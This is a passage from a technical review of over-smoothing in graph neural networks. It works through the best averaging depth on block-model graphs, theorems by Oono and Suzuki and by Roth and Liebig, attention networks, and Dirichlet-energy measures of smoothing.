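In a graph with N = 2,000, p = 0.03 and q = 0.01, a node has about 30 neighbours in its own class and 10 in the other, and r = 0.5. If the features have means of 1 and 1.5 and a variance of 1, as in the simulations by Wu, Chen and colleagues, the raw z-score is 0.25, so the features alone classify 60% of the nodes correctly.

One step averages 40 independent values, so the noise variance falls to 1/40. After two steps, about 40 of the roughly 1,600 walks from a node return to it, which gives its own noise a weight of 1/40 and adds 0.0006 to the sum of squared weights. The other walks end all over the graph, often several at the same node, and add about 0.0012. The variance is then 0.0018 and the standard deviation 0.042. From the fourth step on, the variance is practically at its floor of 1/2,000.

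| Steps | Gap between class means, relative to the start | Noise standard deviation | z-score relative to raw features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.158 | 3.2 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.042 | 5.9 | 93% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.024 | 5.2 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.023 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.022 | 1.4 | 64% |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.7 | 57% |

Two steps are best, and after six the classifier does worse than with no averaging.

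The halving rule slightly underestimates the gap, though. After the first step, a walker has about a 1 in 41 chance of going straight back along the edge it came by, which undoes one halving instead of adding another. With these returns included, the relative z-scores for one to six steps are about 3.2, 6.4, 6.0, 3.4, 1.9 and 1.0. The peak stays at two steps, but six steps now do about as well as the raw features.

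Even the first averaging step does not always help. It multiplies the z-score by r√d, where d is the average degree, so it helps only if r²d is greater than 1. Here r²d is 10. With 40 neighbours and r = 0.1, meaning 45% of the edges cross between classes, r²d would be 0.4 and a single step would make classification worse.

### Why the best depth grows so slowly

Denoising works as long as each step brings in nodes that have not contributed before. In a random graph with average degree d, a node reaches nearly all the others in about log N / log d steps. For the example this is 2.1, in good agreement with the peak at two. A random graph must have a degree of at least about log N to be connected, so Wu, Chen and colleagues conclude that mixing takes over after a number of layers that grows no faster than a constant times

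log N / log(log N).

They give a value of about 8 for an example with a million nodes. That figure uses base-10 logarithms, which give 6/0.78 = 7.7. The threshold for connectivity uses natural logarithms, which give 13.8/2.6 = 5.3. The base matters because the formula takes a logarithm of a logarithm, but either figure is only a rough guide because the constant is unknown.

In simulations with 2,000 nodes and q = 0.0038, Wu, Chen and colleagues found that raising p increased accuracy and moved the best depth to later layers, closely matching the depths they had predicted. Sparser graphs also need more steps. With p = 0.0114, a node has only about 15 neighbours, r is still 0.5, and the z-score peaks at three steps.

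When a layer has a single feature, its trainable weight is one number that multiplies the gap and the noise alike, so it cannot change the z-score. Yet networks with trainable weights lost their advantage over raw features at a smaller depth than networks without them. Widening the layers gradually removed this difference, so part of the loss came from training difficulty. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, networks with and without weights did about equally well at shallow depths, but beyond ten layers the ones with weights were much worse.

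On the same three citation networks, Wu, Chen and colleagues measured the distances between class means and the variance within each class as they added averaging steps. Both shrank, and the variance within each class levelled off after a few steps, as the model predicts.

### Subtracting the noise that all nodes share

The rise and fall of the z-score depends on the floor σ²/N. If the noise kept shrinking faster than the gap, there would be no best depth. So where does the floor come from? An appendix by Wu, Chen and colleagues gives its exact value on a connected graph that is not bipartite:

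σ² × (the sum of the squared degrees) / (the sum of the degrees)²,

which equals σ²/N only if all degrees are the same. This is the variance of the degree-weighted mean to which every node converges. At great depth, then, the noise is a single error that moves all nodes up or down by the same amount.

If a classifier's threshold is fixed in advance at the midpoint between the means, accuracy drops towards 50% once this shift exceeds half the remaining gap, because most nodes then fall on the same side. Subtracting the degree-weighted mean of the features, which averaging does not change, corrects for the shift without any labels. A classifier with an intercept can also learn the shift from labelled nodes of the same graph.

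If the classifier in the example subtracts the mean, the remaining noise fades at every step, and the z-score relative to raw features rises to about 7 after two steps, 16 after three and 40 after six. It levels off a little above that, because one part of the noise follows the same pattern as the classes and fades exactly as fast as the class signal. There is no longer a finite optimal number of steps. Some errors remain because the graph is random. About one node in a thousand has at least as many neighbours in the other class as in its own, and no amount of averaging makes that node typical of its class.

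In *Analysis of Corrected Graph Convolutions*, Wang, Baranwal and Fountoulakis (2024) make the same objection in general form. They object that the earlier analysis treats the distribution of a single node's value and ignores the correlations between nodes. Their corrected averaging removes the smooth component from the propagation matrix. For the two-class block model, they prove that each corrected step multiplies the fraction of misclassified nodes by about 1/(r²d) until that fraction is of the order of 1/(r²d), after which more steps neither help nor hurt. The theorem does not determine constant factors (or, for the symmetrically normalised matrix, a factor of log N), and it requires degrees of at least about log² N. In the example, 1/(r²d) is 0.1, but the real error would be far below 10%.

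In simulations with 2,000 nodes and 20 features, Wang and colleagues found that an ordinary GCN performed worse as they added averaging steps, while the corrected versions stayed accurate even with much noisier features.

This does not explain why the classifier in the simulations by Wu, Chen and colleagues lost accuracy where the z-score predicts, since it learns its own intercept and so should not have. After ten smoothing steps the gap between the class means has shrunk from 0.5 to less than 0.002, and training may not have placed the threshold precisely enough in a limited number of gradient steps. The classifier would then lose accuracy in practice even though the information is still there.

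### Several classes that fade at different speeds

The correction helped less on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Wang and colleagues report that every method lost accuracy with depth on these datasets, although the corrected methods levelled off at a much higher accuracy. Their explanation is that information about several classes is spread over several eigenvectors, which usually have different eigenvalues. After many corrected steps, little remains except the component that fades most slowly, which may not separate every class. For example, a component that separates physics papers from biology papers can't divide the biology papers into two subjects.

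In their synthetic graphs with several classes of equal size, all the class components have the same frequency, so none comes to dominate. Accuracy on these graphs kept rising with further corrected steps. Real networks, whose class components differ in frequency, therefore still have a best depth even without the shared shift, and that depth depends on how far apart the frequencies are.

### Graphs with only a few neighbours per node

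These block-model results assume that degrees grow with the size of the graph, but Cora's average degree is only 4. *The Value of Depth in Message Passing on Sparse Graphs* (Baranwal, 2026) analyses the case in which the average degree Δ stays fixed as the graph grows, so a node's neighbourhood looks like a random tree.

The classifier in this analysis adds up the evidence from every node within a certain distance. Instead of averaging uniformly, it weights the evidence from a node k edges away by about r^k, because more distant labels agree less reliably with the node's own. The roughly Δ^k nodes at distance k together contribute a signal that scales like (r²Δ)^k and noise that scales like (r²Δ)^(k/2). The signal-to-noise ratio therefore rises with k if r²Δ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. This is the same quantity that decided whether one averaging step helps.

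If r²Δ is below 1, distant layers carry almost no information. Baranwal proves that the change in error from each added layer shrinks geometrically, so a small, fixed number of layers achieves nearly all the possible improvement. If r²Δ is above 1, each layer adds more information than the one before, and the error falls quickly to a floor. The proven floor is at most of order 16/(r²Δ − 1), so the guarantee is uninformative unless r²Δ exceeds 17, and for sparser graphs the evidence comes from simulations. With four neighbours per node, r²Δ is above 1 only if fewer than a quarter of the edges join different classes.

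Nodes without neighbours can be classified only from their own features, so smoothing cannot help them at any depth. They make up a fraction e^(−Δ) of the graph, or 1.8% when Δ = 4.

Beyond some depth, this classifier's error gradually rises, because the rule treats pieces of evidence that arrive through the same intermediate node as independent. In one constructed case, going from two layers to three raises the error by at least 3.7 percentage points. Exact belief propagation, which combines the evidence correctly, never gets worse with depth. The harm therefore comes from how a model weights the evidence from deeper neighbourhoods.

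### Proofs that a best depth exists

*Not too little, not too much* (Keriven, 2022) was the first paper to prove, in one model, that some averaging helps and too much harms. Each node in this model has hidden coordinates, and two nodes share a strong edge if their coordinates are close. The observed features are a projection of these coordinates, which loses information that averaging over the graph can partly restore. The learner is ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

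In an example with two hidden coordinates, the first has variance 2 and determines the response, while the second has variance 0.5 and is irrelevant. The only observed feature is a mixture of the two. One averaging step multiplies a coordinate with variance v by 1/(1 + 1/v), which is 2/3 for the first and 1/3 for the second. The irrelevant part shrinks more, so the averaged feature predicts the response better.

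Keriven derives a formula for the error when the graph is large. It gives the following shares of the response's variance that the prediction misses:

| Averaging steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.01 | 20% | 5.9% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 4.2% | 13% |
| No penalty | 20% | 5.9% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

With a penalty, three steps are best. Without one, the formula has no minimum, because a larger coefficient can make up for the shrinkage, as larger weights can in SGC. The best depth in this example therefore depends on the penalty as well as the graph. Keriven proves the formula only for zero and one step and extrapolates it to more steps, though it matched simulations well.

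Smoothing can also make the prediction worse at every step. This happens when the response depends on the coordinate with the smaller variance, because averaging removes that coordinate first.

For classification, Keriven places the two classes in two well-separated clouds of hidden coordinates. One step barely moves the centres of the clouds but cuts the variance within each to a quarter, so each class contracts faster than the two merge. Classification is better after one step than after none, and better after none than after infinitely many. These two comparisons prove that a best finite depth exists, but they don't determine what it is. On Cora and Citeseer, plots of the features show papers of the same class drawing together after 10 steps and nearly all papers in one spot after 500.

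### Depth and overlapping neighbourhoods

A recent statistical theory gives a different reason to keep the number of steps small. In *Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs using Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Donnat and colleagues (2026) study how to predict a number at each node when only a fraction π of the nodes have known values. They assume that this number is a smooth function of features filtered by a polynomial of degree k in the propagation matrix. Averaging helps here, whether or not the features are noisy, because the target depends on the neighbours' features. The network applies L averaging steps and passes a learned weighted sum of all the steps' results to an ordinary ReLU network.

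Their bound on the prediction error contains the factor

m²/π,

where m is the largest number of nodes whose features can influence one prediction. If a node has at most Δ neighbours, counting itself, m can be as large as Δ^L, so each further layer can multiply the bound by Δ². The reason is that predictions with overlapping neighbourhoods are not independent, and dependent observations contain less information than the same number of independent ones. Too few layers cannot reproduce the filter, while extra layers only add to this penalty, so Chen and colleagues recommend keeping L close to k.

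This is an upper bound, and their experiments suggest it is loose for averaging. On graphs with a few very well connected nodes, the error rose considerably with the largest degree when the network summed over neighbours, but much less when it averaged. On the larger graphs, the error also depended on labels less strongly than 1/π, growing roughly as (1/π)^0.67 with 3,200 nodes.

The size of the penalty depends on the shape of the graph. On a ring, each layer adds only two nodes to a neighbourhood, so m grows slowly and extra layers add little to the penalty. Chen and colleagues point out that adding a few shortcuts across the ring can make m grow exponentially.

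## Networks with weights and nonlinearities

So far, the rules for which components fade cover only averaging, either alone or followed by a classifier. A full GCN also applies a learned weight matrix and a ReLU in every layer. Can these weights undo the smoothing?

### What weights and ReLU do to the frequencies

Write the feature matrix as

X = the sum over i of u_i c_i,

where c_i = u_iᵀX is a row vector with the amount of the eigenvector u_i in each column of X. Averaging and then multiplying by the weights gives

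S̃XW = the sum over i of (1 − λ̃_i) u_i (c_i W).

The weights change the row c_i but not u_i. They mix the columns (channel mixing) but never move any of the signal from one frequency to another.

ReLU mixes frequencies. On the four-node path, it turns the eigenvector for λ̃ = 0.271, (0.617, 0.346, −0.346, −0.617), into (0.617, 0.346, 0, 0). The result has coefficients of 0.5 on the original eigenvector, 0.465 on the smooth one and 0.183 on the one for λ̃ = 0.833. In general, the components therefore can't be followed separately through a ReLU network, and theorems about such networks usually track a single number instead.

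### Oono and Suzuki's theorem

The number that Oono and Suzuki track is the distance d(X) between the features and the smooth subspace. Its square is the sum of the squared lengths of the rows c_i over all positive frequencies. Their theorem needs two constants:

- μ is the largest value of |1 − λ̃_i| among the positive frequencies, so it belongs to the component that fades most slowly.
- s is the largest singular value of the weight matrix W, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a row vector.

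For one GCN layer,

d(ReLU(S̃XW)) ≤ sμ · d(X).

If s is now the largest singular value of any layer's weight matrix, then after K layers the features' distance from the smooth subspace is at most (sμ)^K times its initial value. When sμ is below 1, the features approach that subspace exponentially fast, whatever the input.

The proof covers the three operations in turn. Averaging multiplies each row c_i by 1 − λ̃_i. For the rows that count towards the distance, this factor is at most μ in absolute value, so averaging multiplies the distance by at most μ. The weight matrix replaces c_i with c_i W, which is at most s times as long, so it multiplies the distance by at most s.

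ReLU is the harder step. It acts on each column separately, so take a single signal x on a connected graph, and let e be the smooth eigenvector, scaled to length 1. Split x into p − q, where p holds the positive values and q the sizes of the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. ReLU keeps p and deletes q. The squared distance of a signal from the smooth subspace is its squared length minus the square of its smooth part, so for x it is

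‖x‖² − (eᵀx)².

No node has both a positive and a negative value, so ‖x‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖q‖². Expanding (eᵀp − eᵀq)² and subtracting gives

d(x)² − d(p)² = [‖q‖² − (eᵀq)²] + 2(eᵀp)(eᵀq).

The bracket is nonnegative because the part of q along e is never longer than q, and the last term is nonnegative because e, p and q have no negative entries. So ReLU never increases the distance. In the path example, it reduces the distance from 1 to 0.53. If the graph has several components, the same argument applies to each.

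The proof requires the smooth eigenvector, whose entries are proportional to √(d_i + 1), to have no negative entries. If the eigenvector were instead (1, −1)/√2 on two nodes, the signal (1, −1) would be at distance 0 from the subspace, and ReLU would turn it into (1, 0), at distance 0.71. Oono and Suzuki plotted a two-node case of this kind and found that the signal does not stay in the subspace after reaching it.

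The proof above has a short extension to leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number α instead of setting them to zero, although they thought this extension was far from trivial. The difference between the squared distances becomes (1 − α²) times the bracket plus 2(1 − α)(eᵀp)(eᵀq), and neither term is negative when α is between 0 and 1.

### How much the bound covers

If s is below 1, the theorem implies little about smoothing. Neither S̃ nor ReLU can make the features larger, so every layer multiplies their overall size by at most s, and they all shrink to zero, which is called norm collapse. The theorem is informative only when s lies between 1 and 1/μ.

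For Cora, this range runs from 1 to about 1.0036, because the slowest component takes about 192 steps to halve. The upper limits for Citeseer and Pubmed are 1.0013 and 1.0096. A trained weight matrix will almost never fall in such a narrow range.

When sμ is above 1, the theorem does not determine whether the distance grows or shrinks. Oono and Suzuki constructed a two-node example in which it grows, and another in which it shrinks because ReLU removes half of it at each step.

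Dense graphs have a wider range. Oono and Suzuki proved that in a random graph where every pair of nodes has the same chance p of an edge, all positive eigenvalues of L̃ gather around 1 as the graph grows, provided that the number of neighbours per node grows faster than log N. Then μ tends to 0, and the limit on s rises without bound. Their explicit guarantee is

s < (1/7) √((Np − p + 1) / log(4N/ε)),

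with probability at least 1 − ε for large enough N. The constants are pessimistic. With 20,000 nodes and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side exceeds 1 only when nodes have around 700 neighbours each. But a random graph with 100 neighbours per node already has a μ of about 0.2, so the true limit there is about 5.

### Tests on random graphs and on a denser Cora

Oono and Suzuki measured how tight the bound is on random graphs of 1,000 nodes. They ran untrained ten-layer GCNs with 32 features per layer and scaled the weights so that s was 0.1, 1 or 10. The products sμ were about 0.006, 0.2 and 1.9. The bound was close to the measured distances when sμ was small and loose when it was large. At the largest product, the bound would allow the distance to grow about 750-fold over ten layers.

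The bound is loose because it assumes that W stretches the relevant rows as much as it can at every layer. The largest singular value of a large square matrix of independent random numbers is about twice the factor by which it typically stretches a vector, and ReLU usually reduces the distance as well.

They then trained GCNs on the version of Cora with added random edges. The 2,495 new edges reduced the number of connected components from 78 to two and raised the limit 1/μ to 1.11. In almost all configurations, networks with s above the limit were more accurate than those with s below it, and those with s = 10 did better than networks with unconstrained weights. When they left the weights unconstrained in a three-layer network, s did not drop below the limit during training. In shallow networks with good accuracy, s rose steadily.

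These results agree with the theorem, but a network with small weights has other problems. Its outputs are tiny, so its predicted class probabilities are all nearly equal and it is hard to train. Oono and Suzuki also measured the ratio of the part of each network's output outside the smooth subspace to the part inside it. The logarithm of this ratio had a correlation of 0.55 with accuracy, or 0.83 with the one-layer networks excluded. They pointed out that s also correlates with accuracy, so this correlation does not establish that the part outside the subspace causes the good predictions.

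### A shorter proof with the Dirichlet energy

*A Note on Over-Smoothing for Graph Neural Networks* (Cai and Wang, 2020) reaches the same limit by tracking the Dirichlet energy, the trace of XᵀL̃X. The energy is the sum of λ̃_i‖c_i‖² over the rows c_i, so it goes to zero exactly when the distance does.

Again the averaging multiplies the energy by at most μ², and the weights multiply it by at most s². ReLU takes only a line or two here. The energy of one column is the sum over edges of

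(x_i/√(d_i + 1) − x_j/√(d_j + 1))².

ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, and dividing by a positive number before or after ReLU gives the same result, so no edge's term can grow. The same holds for leaky ReLU. Tanh and the sigmoid lack the scaling property, so an edge's term can grow unless all nodes have the same degree.

Cai and Wang's lemma about averaging has a small error. It uses the factor (1 − λ̃)², where λ̃ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of L̃, but the component that decays most slowly can belong to the largest eigenvalue instead. For example, if there are two groups of three nodes and every node is linked to all three nodes of the other group, the eigenvalues of L̃ are 0, 0.75 and 1.5. The lemma implies that averaging cuts the energy to at most 1/16 of its previous value, but the component at 1.5 keeps 1/4 of its energy. Using μ² as the factor corrects the lemma, and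 on Cora the two factors are the same.

"A Note on Over-Smoothing for Graph Neural Networks" calls over-smoothing a misnomer in a footnote, because its theorem shows that the energy falls, not that the energy divided by the squared norm of the features does. The paper leaves open how that ratio behaves in deep networks.

### Shrinking is not the same as smoothing

The distinction matters for ReLU networks because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. In a GCN without bias terms, doubling every weight matrix therefore multiplies the features after K layers by 2^K, which leaves the differences between nodes unchanged relative to the size of the features.

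Doubling the weights doubles s, which can move a network from below the limit 1/μ to above it. The limit therefore can't distinguish networks whose features line up with the smooth subspace from networks whose features do not. It gives a condition under which the absolute distance to that subspace must vanish.

*Rank Collapse Causes Over-Smoothing and Over-Correlation in Graph Neural Networks* (Roth and Liebig, 2023) demonstrated this on Cora. In three types of deep network with random weights, the Dirichlet energy and the overall size of the features both went to zero. Multiplying the same weights by 2 prevented both. Someone looking only at the energy would conclude that only the unscaled networks over-smooth.

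A small example has the opposite pattern. Take a linear network on the four-node path with one feature and the weight 2 in every layer, so that sμ is about 1.46 and the theorem does not apply. Start with a signal that is almost entirely the slowest-fading component, plus a trace of the smooth one:

| Layers | Size of the smooth part | Distance from the smooth subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
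| 10 | 10.2 | 43 |
| 20 | 10,500 | 1,870 |
| 30 | 10.7 million | 81,000 |

The features' distance from the smooth subspace grows at every layer, but after 30 layers it is less than 1% of the size of their smooth part, so the features are almost aligned with that subspace.

### Rank collapse

Roth and Liebig's theorem concerns this relative behaviour, for networks without nonlinearities. After K layers with weight matrices W_1 to W_K, the features are

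the sum over i of (1 − λ̃_i)^K u_i (c_i W_1 ⋯ W_K).

The same product of weight matrices multiplies every frequency component, so no choice of weights can amplify one frequency over another as such. Relative to the smooth component, component i shrinks by a factor of |1 − λ̃_i|^K, unless the product happens to lengthen its row far more than the smooth row.

The exception is a product of weight matrices that nearly cancels the smooth row. Roth and Liebig prove that the probability of this goes to zero as depth grows, so their result holds for almost all weights, whatever their size. They argue that gradient descent is unlikely to find the exceptions, and that a slight change in the input would undo the cancellation.

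The first argument is weaker at moderate depths, because trained weights are not random draws and a classifier can learn to cancel the smooth row, as with SGC.

The argument holds for any propagation matrix, not only S̃. The eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value come to dominate. If there is only one, every feature column approaches a multiple of it, which is rank collapse. This also explains why Jin and colleagues found that feature columns in deep networks become strongly correlated even when the nodes stay distinct. Roth notes that if several eigenvalues tie for the largest, the rank is low but can be more than one. On Cora, S̃ has the eigenvalue 1 once for each of the graph's 78 components, so up to 78 independent columns can remain.

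The collapse is a statement about the limit. At any finite depth the exact rank can stay high, as a counterexample by Oono and Suzuki shows. They took a connected four-node graph, three non-negative features and identity matrices as weights, so that ReLU never changes anything. The rank stays at three at every depth, although the features get ever closer to a matrix of rank one. (How to measure such near-collapse is a topic for the next section.)

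For networks with ReLU, Roth and Liebig give experimental evidence but no proof. They trained eight-layer networks with 32 features to reproduce the labels of all nodes in nine datasets. Networks whose layers used one propagation matrix, even one with learned edge weights, trained slowly and remained unstable on most datasets. Networks whose layers added two terms, A₁XW₁ + A₂XW₂, each with its own learned propagation matrix, fitted all nine almost perfectly within 250 training steps. Because the experiment records only training loss, it can't show whether the training difficulties came from rank collapse or other obstacles.

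### Residual connections and negative eigenvalues

A residual connection also produces a sum of two terms. The identity matrix is the propagation matrix of one, and the usual averaging matrix is that of the other. Di Giovanni, Rowbottom and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding convolution on graphs via energies*, worked out what this makes possible. Their layer is

X_next = X + τSXW,

where S is D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2), without self-loops, τ is a step size, and W is a symmetric matrix that all layers share. There is no nonlinearity between layers.

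Since W is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors of its own. Take the part of the features at graph frequency λ that lies along an eigenvector of W with eigenvalue ω. Each layer multiplies it by

1 + τω(1 − λ).

If ω is positive, this factor is largest at frequency 0. If ω is negative, the factor is above 1 only for frequencies above 1. A triangle has the frequencies 0 and 1.5. With τ = 1 and a W whose eigenvalues are 0.4 and −1, the factors are:

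| Eigenvalue of W | Frequency 0 | Frequency 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 0 | 1.5 |

The largest factor, 1.5, belongs to the highest frequency, so after enough layers that component dominates. In general, high frequencies win if

|ω_min| (λ_max − 1) > ω_max,

where ω_min and ω_max are the most negative and most positive eigenvalues of W. The step size must also be small enough that a negative ω does not overshoot and blow up the smooth component with alternating signs. If the inequality goes the other way, the smooth component wins.

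Di Giovanni and colleagues call the first outcome over-sharpening. It preserves information no better, since all the features again approach multiples of one eigenvector. But at moderate depth it lets a network emphasise differences between neighbours, which can help when linked nodes belong to different classes. In their physical interpretation, positive eigenvalues of W act as attraction along the edges and negative ones as repulsion.

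Self-loops make sharpening harder because they lower the graph's top frequency. With self-loops, Cora's largest Laplacian eigenvalue is about 1.5, so by the same formula sharpening requires the most negative eigenvalue of W to be more than twice as large in magnitude as the most positive.

This result depends on the residual connection. Without it, the factor is τω(1 − λ), which is largest in absolute value at frequency 0 for every ω, as long as the graph is not bipartite. Di Giovanni and colleagues prove that low frequencies then dominate for almost every input, whatever the eigenvalues of W. The result with the residual connection therefore doesn't conflict with Roth and Liebig's theorem, which covers layers with a single term, or with Oono and Suzuki's result, which covers layers without a residual connection.

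Less is known about networks with nonlinearities. Di Giovanni and colleagues prove that, for symmetric weights and a continuous-time version of the network, a more general energy that includes both attraction and repulsion still decreases. This doesn't determine which frequency eventually dominates.

### Large random weights

Epping, René and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks Do Not Always Oversmooth*, found a regime in which nodes stay distinct at any depth without residual connections. They studied networks with random weights of variance σ_w² divided by the layer's width, in the limit of infinite width. Their nonlinearity is a scaled error function, an S-shaped curve that levels off for large inputs, and their propagation matrix is

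I − (g/d_max)(D − A),

where d_max is the largest degree and g is a number between 0 and 1. The rows of this matrix sum to 1, so nodes with identical features stay identical.

Whether the network over-smooths depends on what happens to a small difference between nodes that are otherwise the same. Roughly, each layer multiplies the squared size of such a difference by

σ_w² × (the propagation matrix's response)² × (the mean squared slope of the nonlinearity).

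If this factor is below 1 for every component, differences between nodes die out. If it is above 1 for some component, they grow until the flat ends of the activation function stop them. The same flat ends hold the part that all nodes share to a fixed size. Large weights can therefore amplify differences more than the shared part, which no linear network with random weights would do.

ReLU does not flatten out for large positive inputs. On average, it halves the squared size of both the shared part and the small differences, so σ_w² cancels out of their ratio, leaving only the squared response, which is below 1. For wide random ReLU networks without biases, this calculation therefore gives the same relative fading as plain averaging, however large the weights.

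Epping and colleagues tested their prediction on a two-class block model with 100 nodes. At σ_w² = 1.3 all nodes ended up identical, while at σ_w² = 2 nodes from different communities ended up further apart than nodes from the same one. But the limit depends only on the graph and the network's settings, so the input features are lost at σ_w² = 2 too. A classifier could still beat chance after more than 1,000 layers, because the limit contains the community structure. Networks near the transition kept the most information about the input, and on small block-model graphs their accuracy was best at around 15 layers.

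On Cora, the accuracy of networks just past the transition rose for up to 100 layers and reached that of Kipf and Welling's two-layer GCN. This does not mean that a standard GCN could work at that depth. Cora's largest degree is 168, so with g = 0.9 a paper with four neighbours takes about 2% of its new value from them in each layer. A hundred such layers mix in about as much as two or three ordinary averaging steps. Epping and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why accuracy kept rising to such a depth. These networks are also Gaussian processes, the infinite-width equivalent of a random network, and their hidden layers were not trained by gradient descent.

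The earlier theorems don't cover this regime because they limit the size of the weights. A wide random matrix has a largest singular value of about 2σ_w, so Oono and Suzuki's condition requires σ_w to be below 1/(2μ). The block-model networks at σ_w² = 1.3 were well above this limit and still collapsed, which is another sign that the condition is sufficient but far from necessary.

For S̃, whose rows do not sum to 1, Epping and colleagues report that larger weights also increase the distances between nodes. Their distance measure includes differences due only to node degree. Features in the smooth subspace can also differ in this way, so larger distances do not show that the features stay outside it.

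### Attention

In all of these networks, the propagation matrix is fixed. A graph attention network (GAT) computes it afresh in each layer from the features. The network gives each edge a score e_ij that depends on the features of both nodes, and node i then weights its neighbour j by

P_ij = exp(e_ij) / (the sum over neighbours k of exp(e_ik)).

Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Attention-Based Graph Neural Networks* that, under certain conditions, attention does not prevent over-smoothing. Some researchers had expected it to, because an attention-based network could in principle learn to ignore neighbours from other classes.

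The exponential is never zero, so no neighbour gets zero weight. If the features stay bounded, so do the scores, and every edge's weight stays above a fixed minimum in every layer. For example, if a node has four neighbours and all scores lie between −2 and 2, no weight can be below about 0.6%. The matrices differ from layer to layer, but on a connected graph that has self-loops or is not bipartite, the product of enough of them has only positive entries. Each node's value is then a weighted mean of all nodes' values, so the differences between nodes keep shrinking as more layers follow.

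The proof treats the nonlinearity as multiplying each value by some number between 0 and 1, which holds for ReLU and most common alternatives. The differences between nodes then vanish exponentially. For ReLU, the exponential rate also requires that every feature is regularly negative at some node before the ReLU.

The assumption that keeps the features bounded requires the products of the weight matrices to stay bounded at all depths after every matrix entry is replaced by its absolute value. Epping and colleagues take this to mean σ_w² ≤ 1 for random weights, but it is much stricter because positive and negative entries no longer cancel. For a random 32 × 32 matrix with σ_w = 1, the matrix of absolute values has a largest eigenvalue of about 4.5, so the products grow about 4.5-fold per layer. The theorem therefore applies to networks with quite small weights, which may also suffer norm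 collapse.

Roth and Liebig's linear result for attention assumes a minimum edge weight directly and does not limit the size of the weights. It concerns the relative alignment of the features for almost all weights. Using several attention heads, which compute separate attention weights and combine the results, does not easily avoid this result, because all the matrices involved have rows that sum to 1 and so share the constant signal as their dominant eigenvector.

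Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues also trained 128-layer GATs and GCNs on six datasets, including Cora and three small networks of web pages in which linked pages mostly differ in class. In both models the differences between nodes decayed exponentially with depth, though more slowly in the GATs. The GCNs used the random-walk average, which is attention with equal weight on all neighbours. They measured the differences without dividing by the size of the features, so some of the decay could be norm collapse. Guan and Shi later found that attention networks also over-smooth by broader measures than the Dirichlet energy.

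## How over-smoothing is measured

The measure that Wu and colleagues applied to attention networks cannot distinguish over-smoothing from norm collapse. Other measures are zero only for a signal that the network never approaches. The same features can therefore count as over-smoothed by one measure but not by another.

### Three Dirichlet energies

The Dirichlet energy of a feature matrix X is the trace of XᵀMX for some Laplacian M. If x_i is the row of X for node i, the three common choices are:

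- D − A, the unnormalised Laplacian, gives the sum over edges of ‖x_i − x_j‖².
- L, the normalised Laplacian, gives the sum over edges of ‖x_i/√d_i − x_j/√d_j‖².
- L̃, the self-looped Laplacian, gives the sum over edges of ‖x_i/√(d_i + 1) − x_j/√(d_j + 1)‖².

Published formulas also differ by constant factors such as 1/n, which do not affect where the energy is zero. On a connected graph, each energy is zero for exactly one pattern of values, up to scaling. On the four-node path:

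| Signal | Energy with D − A | Energy with L | Energy with L̃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0), the usual starting signal | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| (0.80, 0.98, 0.98, 0.80), its limit under S̃ | 0.065 | 0.023 | 0 |
| (1, 1.41, 1.41, 1), proportional to √d_i | 0.343 | 0 | 0.024 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.172 | 0.034 |

Under repeated averaging with S̃, the unnormalised energy levels off at 0.065. The remaining differences between nodes reflect only their degrees, but you can't tell this from the energy alone. The energy with L̃ is positive for the constant signal, even though its nodes are identical.

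Roth and Liebig used a fourth version, the trace of Xᵀ(I − D^(−1)A)X, in their experiment on Cora. Because the random-walk Laplacian is not symmetric, the trace is not a sum of squares and can be negative. For the signal (1, 1.5, 1.5, 1) on the path, it is −0.25. Weighting each node's term by its degree removes this problem and gives the unnormalised energy again.

### The axioms of Rusch, Bronstein and Mishra

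Rusch, Bronstein and Mishra (2023), in *A Survey on Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, tried to settle which measures are legitimate. They call a function μ with non-negative values a node-similarity measure if, on a connected graph,

1. μ(X) = 0 exactly when all nodes have the same feature vector, and
2. μ(X + Y) ≤ μ(X) + μ(Y) for all X and Y.

A network then over-smooths with respect to μ if constants C₁, C₂ > 0 exist such that the features after layer n satisfy

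μ(X_n) ≤ C₁ e^(−C₂ n).

For a single network of fixed depth, this condition always holds, because a large enough C₁ satisfies it for any finite list of values. It is meaningful only if the same constants must work for any number of layers. For graphs with several components, Rusch and colleagues apply the measure to each component and add the results.

The square root of the unnormalised energy satisfies both axioms. The energy itself violates axiom 2 when Y = X, because doubling X multiplies the energy by four. The mean average distance (MAD), which averages 1 minus the cosine of the angle between neighbours' feature vectors, also fails the axioms. If every node has a single positive feature, all these cosines are 1, so MAD is zero even when the features differ, as in (4, 1, 1, 1).

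MAD is still useful because it depends on the angles between node vectors and not on their size. It is zero when all the vectors are equal, and also in the limit of a GCN, where every node's vector is a positive multiple of the same vector.

### Why the normalised energy breaks the axioms

Rusch and colleagues remarked that one could equivalently divide each node's features by √(d_i + 1) inside the energy. Bison and Sperduti (2025), in *Analysis of Dirichlet Energies as Over-smoothing Measures*, show that this is not equivalent. If every node has the same vector c, the energy with L is

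the sum over edges of ‖c‖² (1/√d_i − 1/√d_j)²,

which is positive as soon as one edge joins nodes of different degree. The energy with L̃ fails in the same way. Only on regular graphs, where all degrees are equal, do the energies agree up to a constant factor.

Bison and Sperduti reject the idea of saving the axiom by letting the measure converge to a nonzero constant, because the energy of a constant signal depends on its value. On the path, the signal (2, 2, 2, 2) has four times the energy of (1, 1, 1, 1), so no single energy value corresponds to all nodes being the same.

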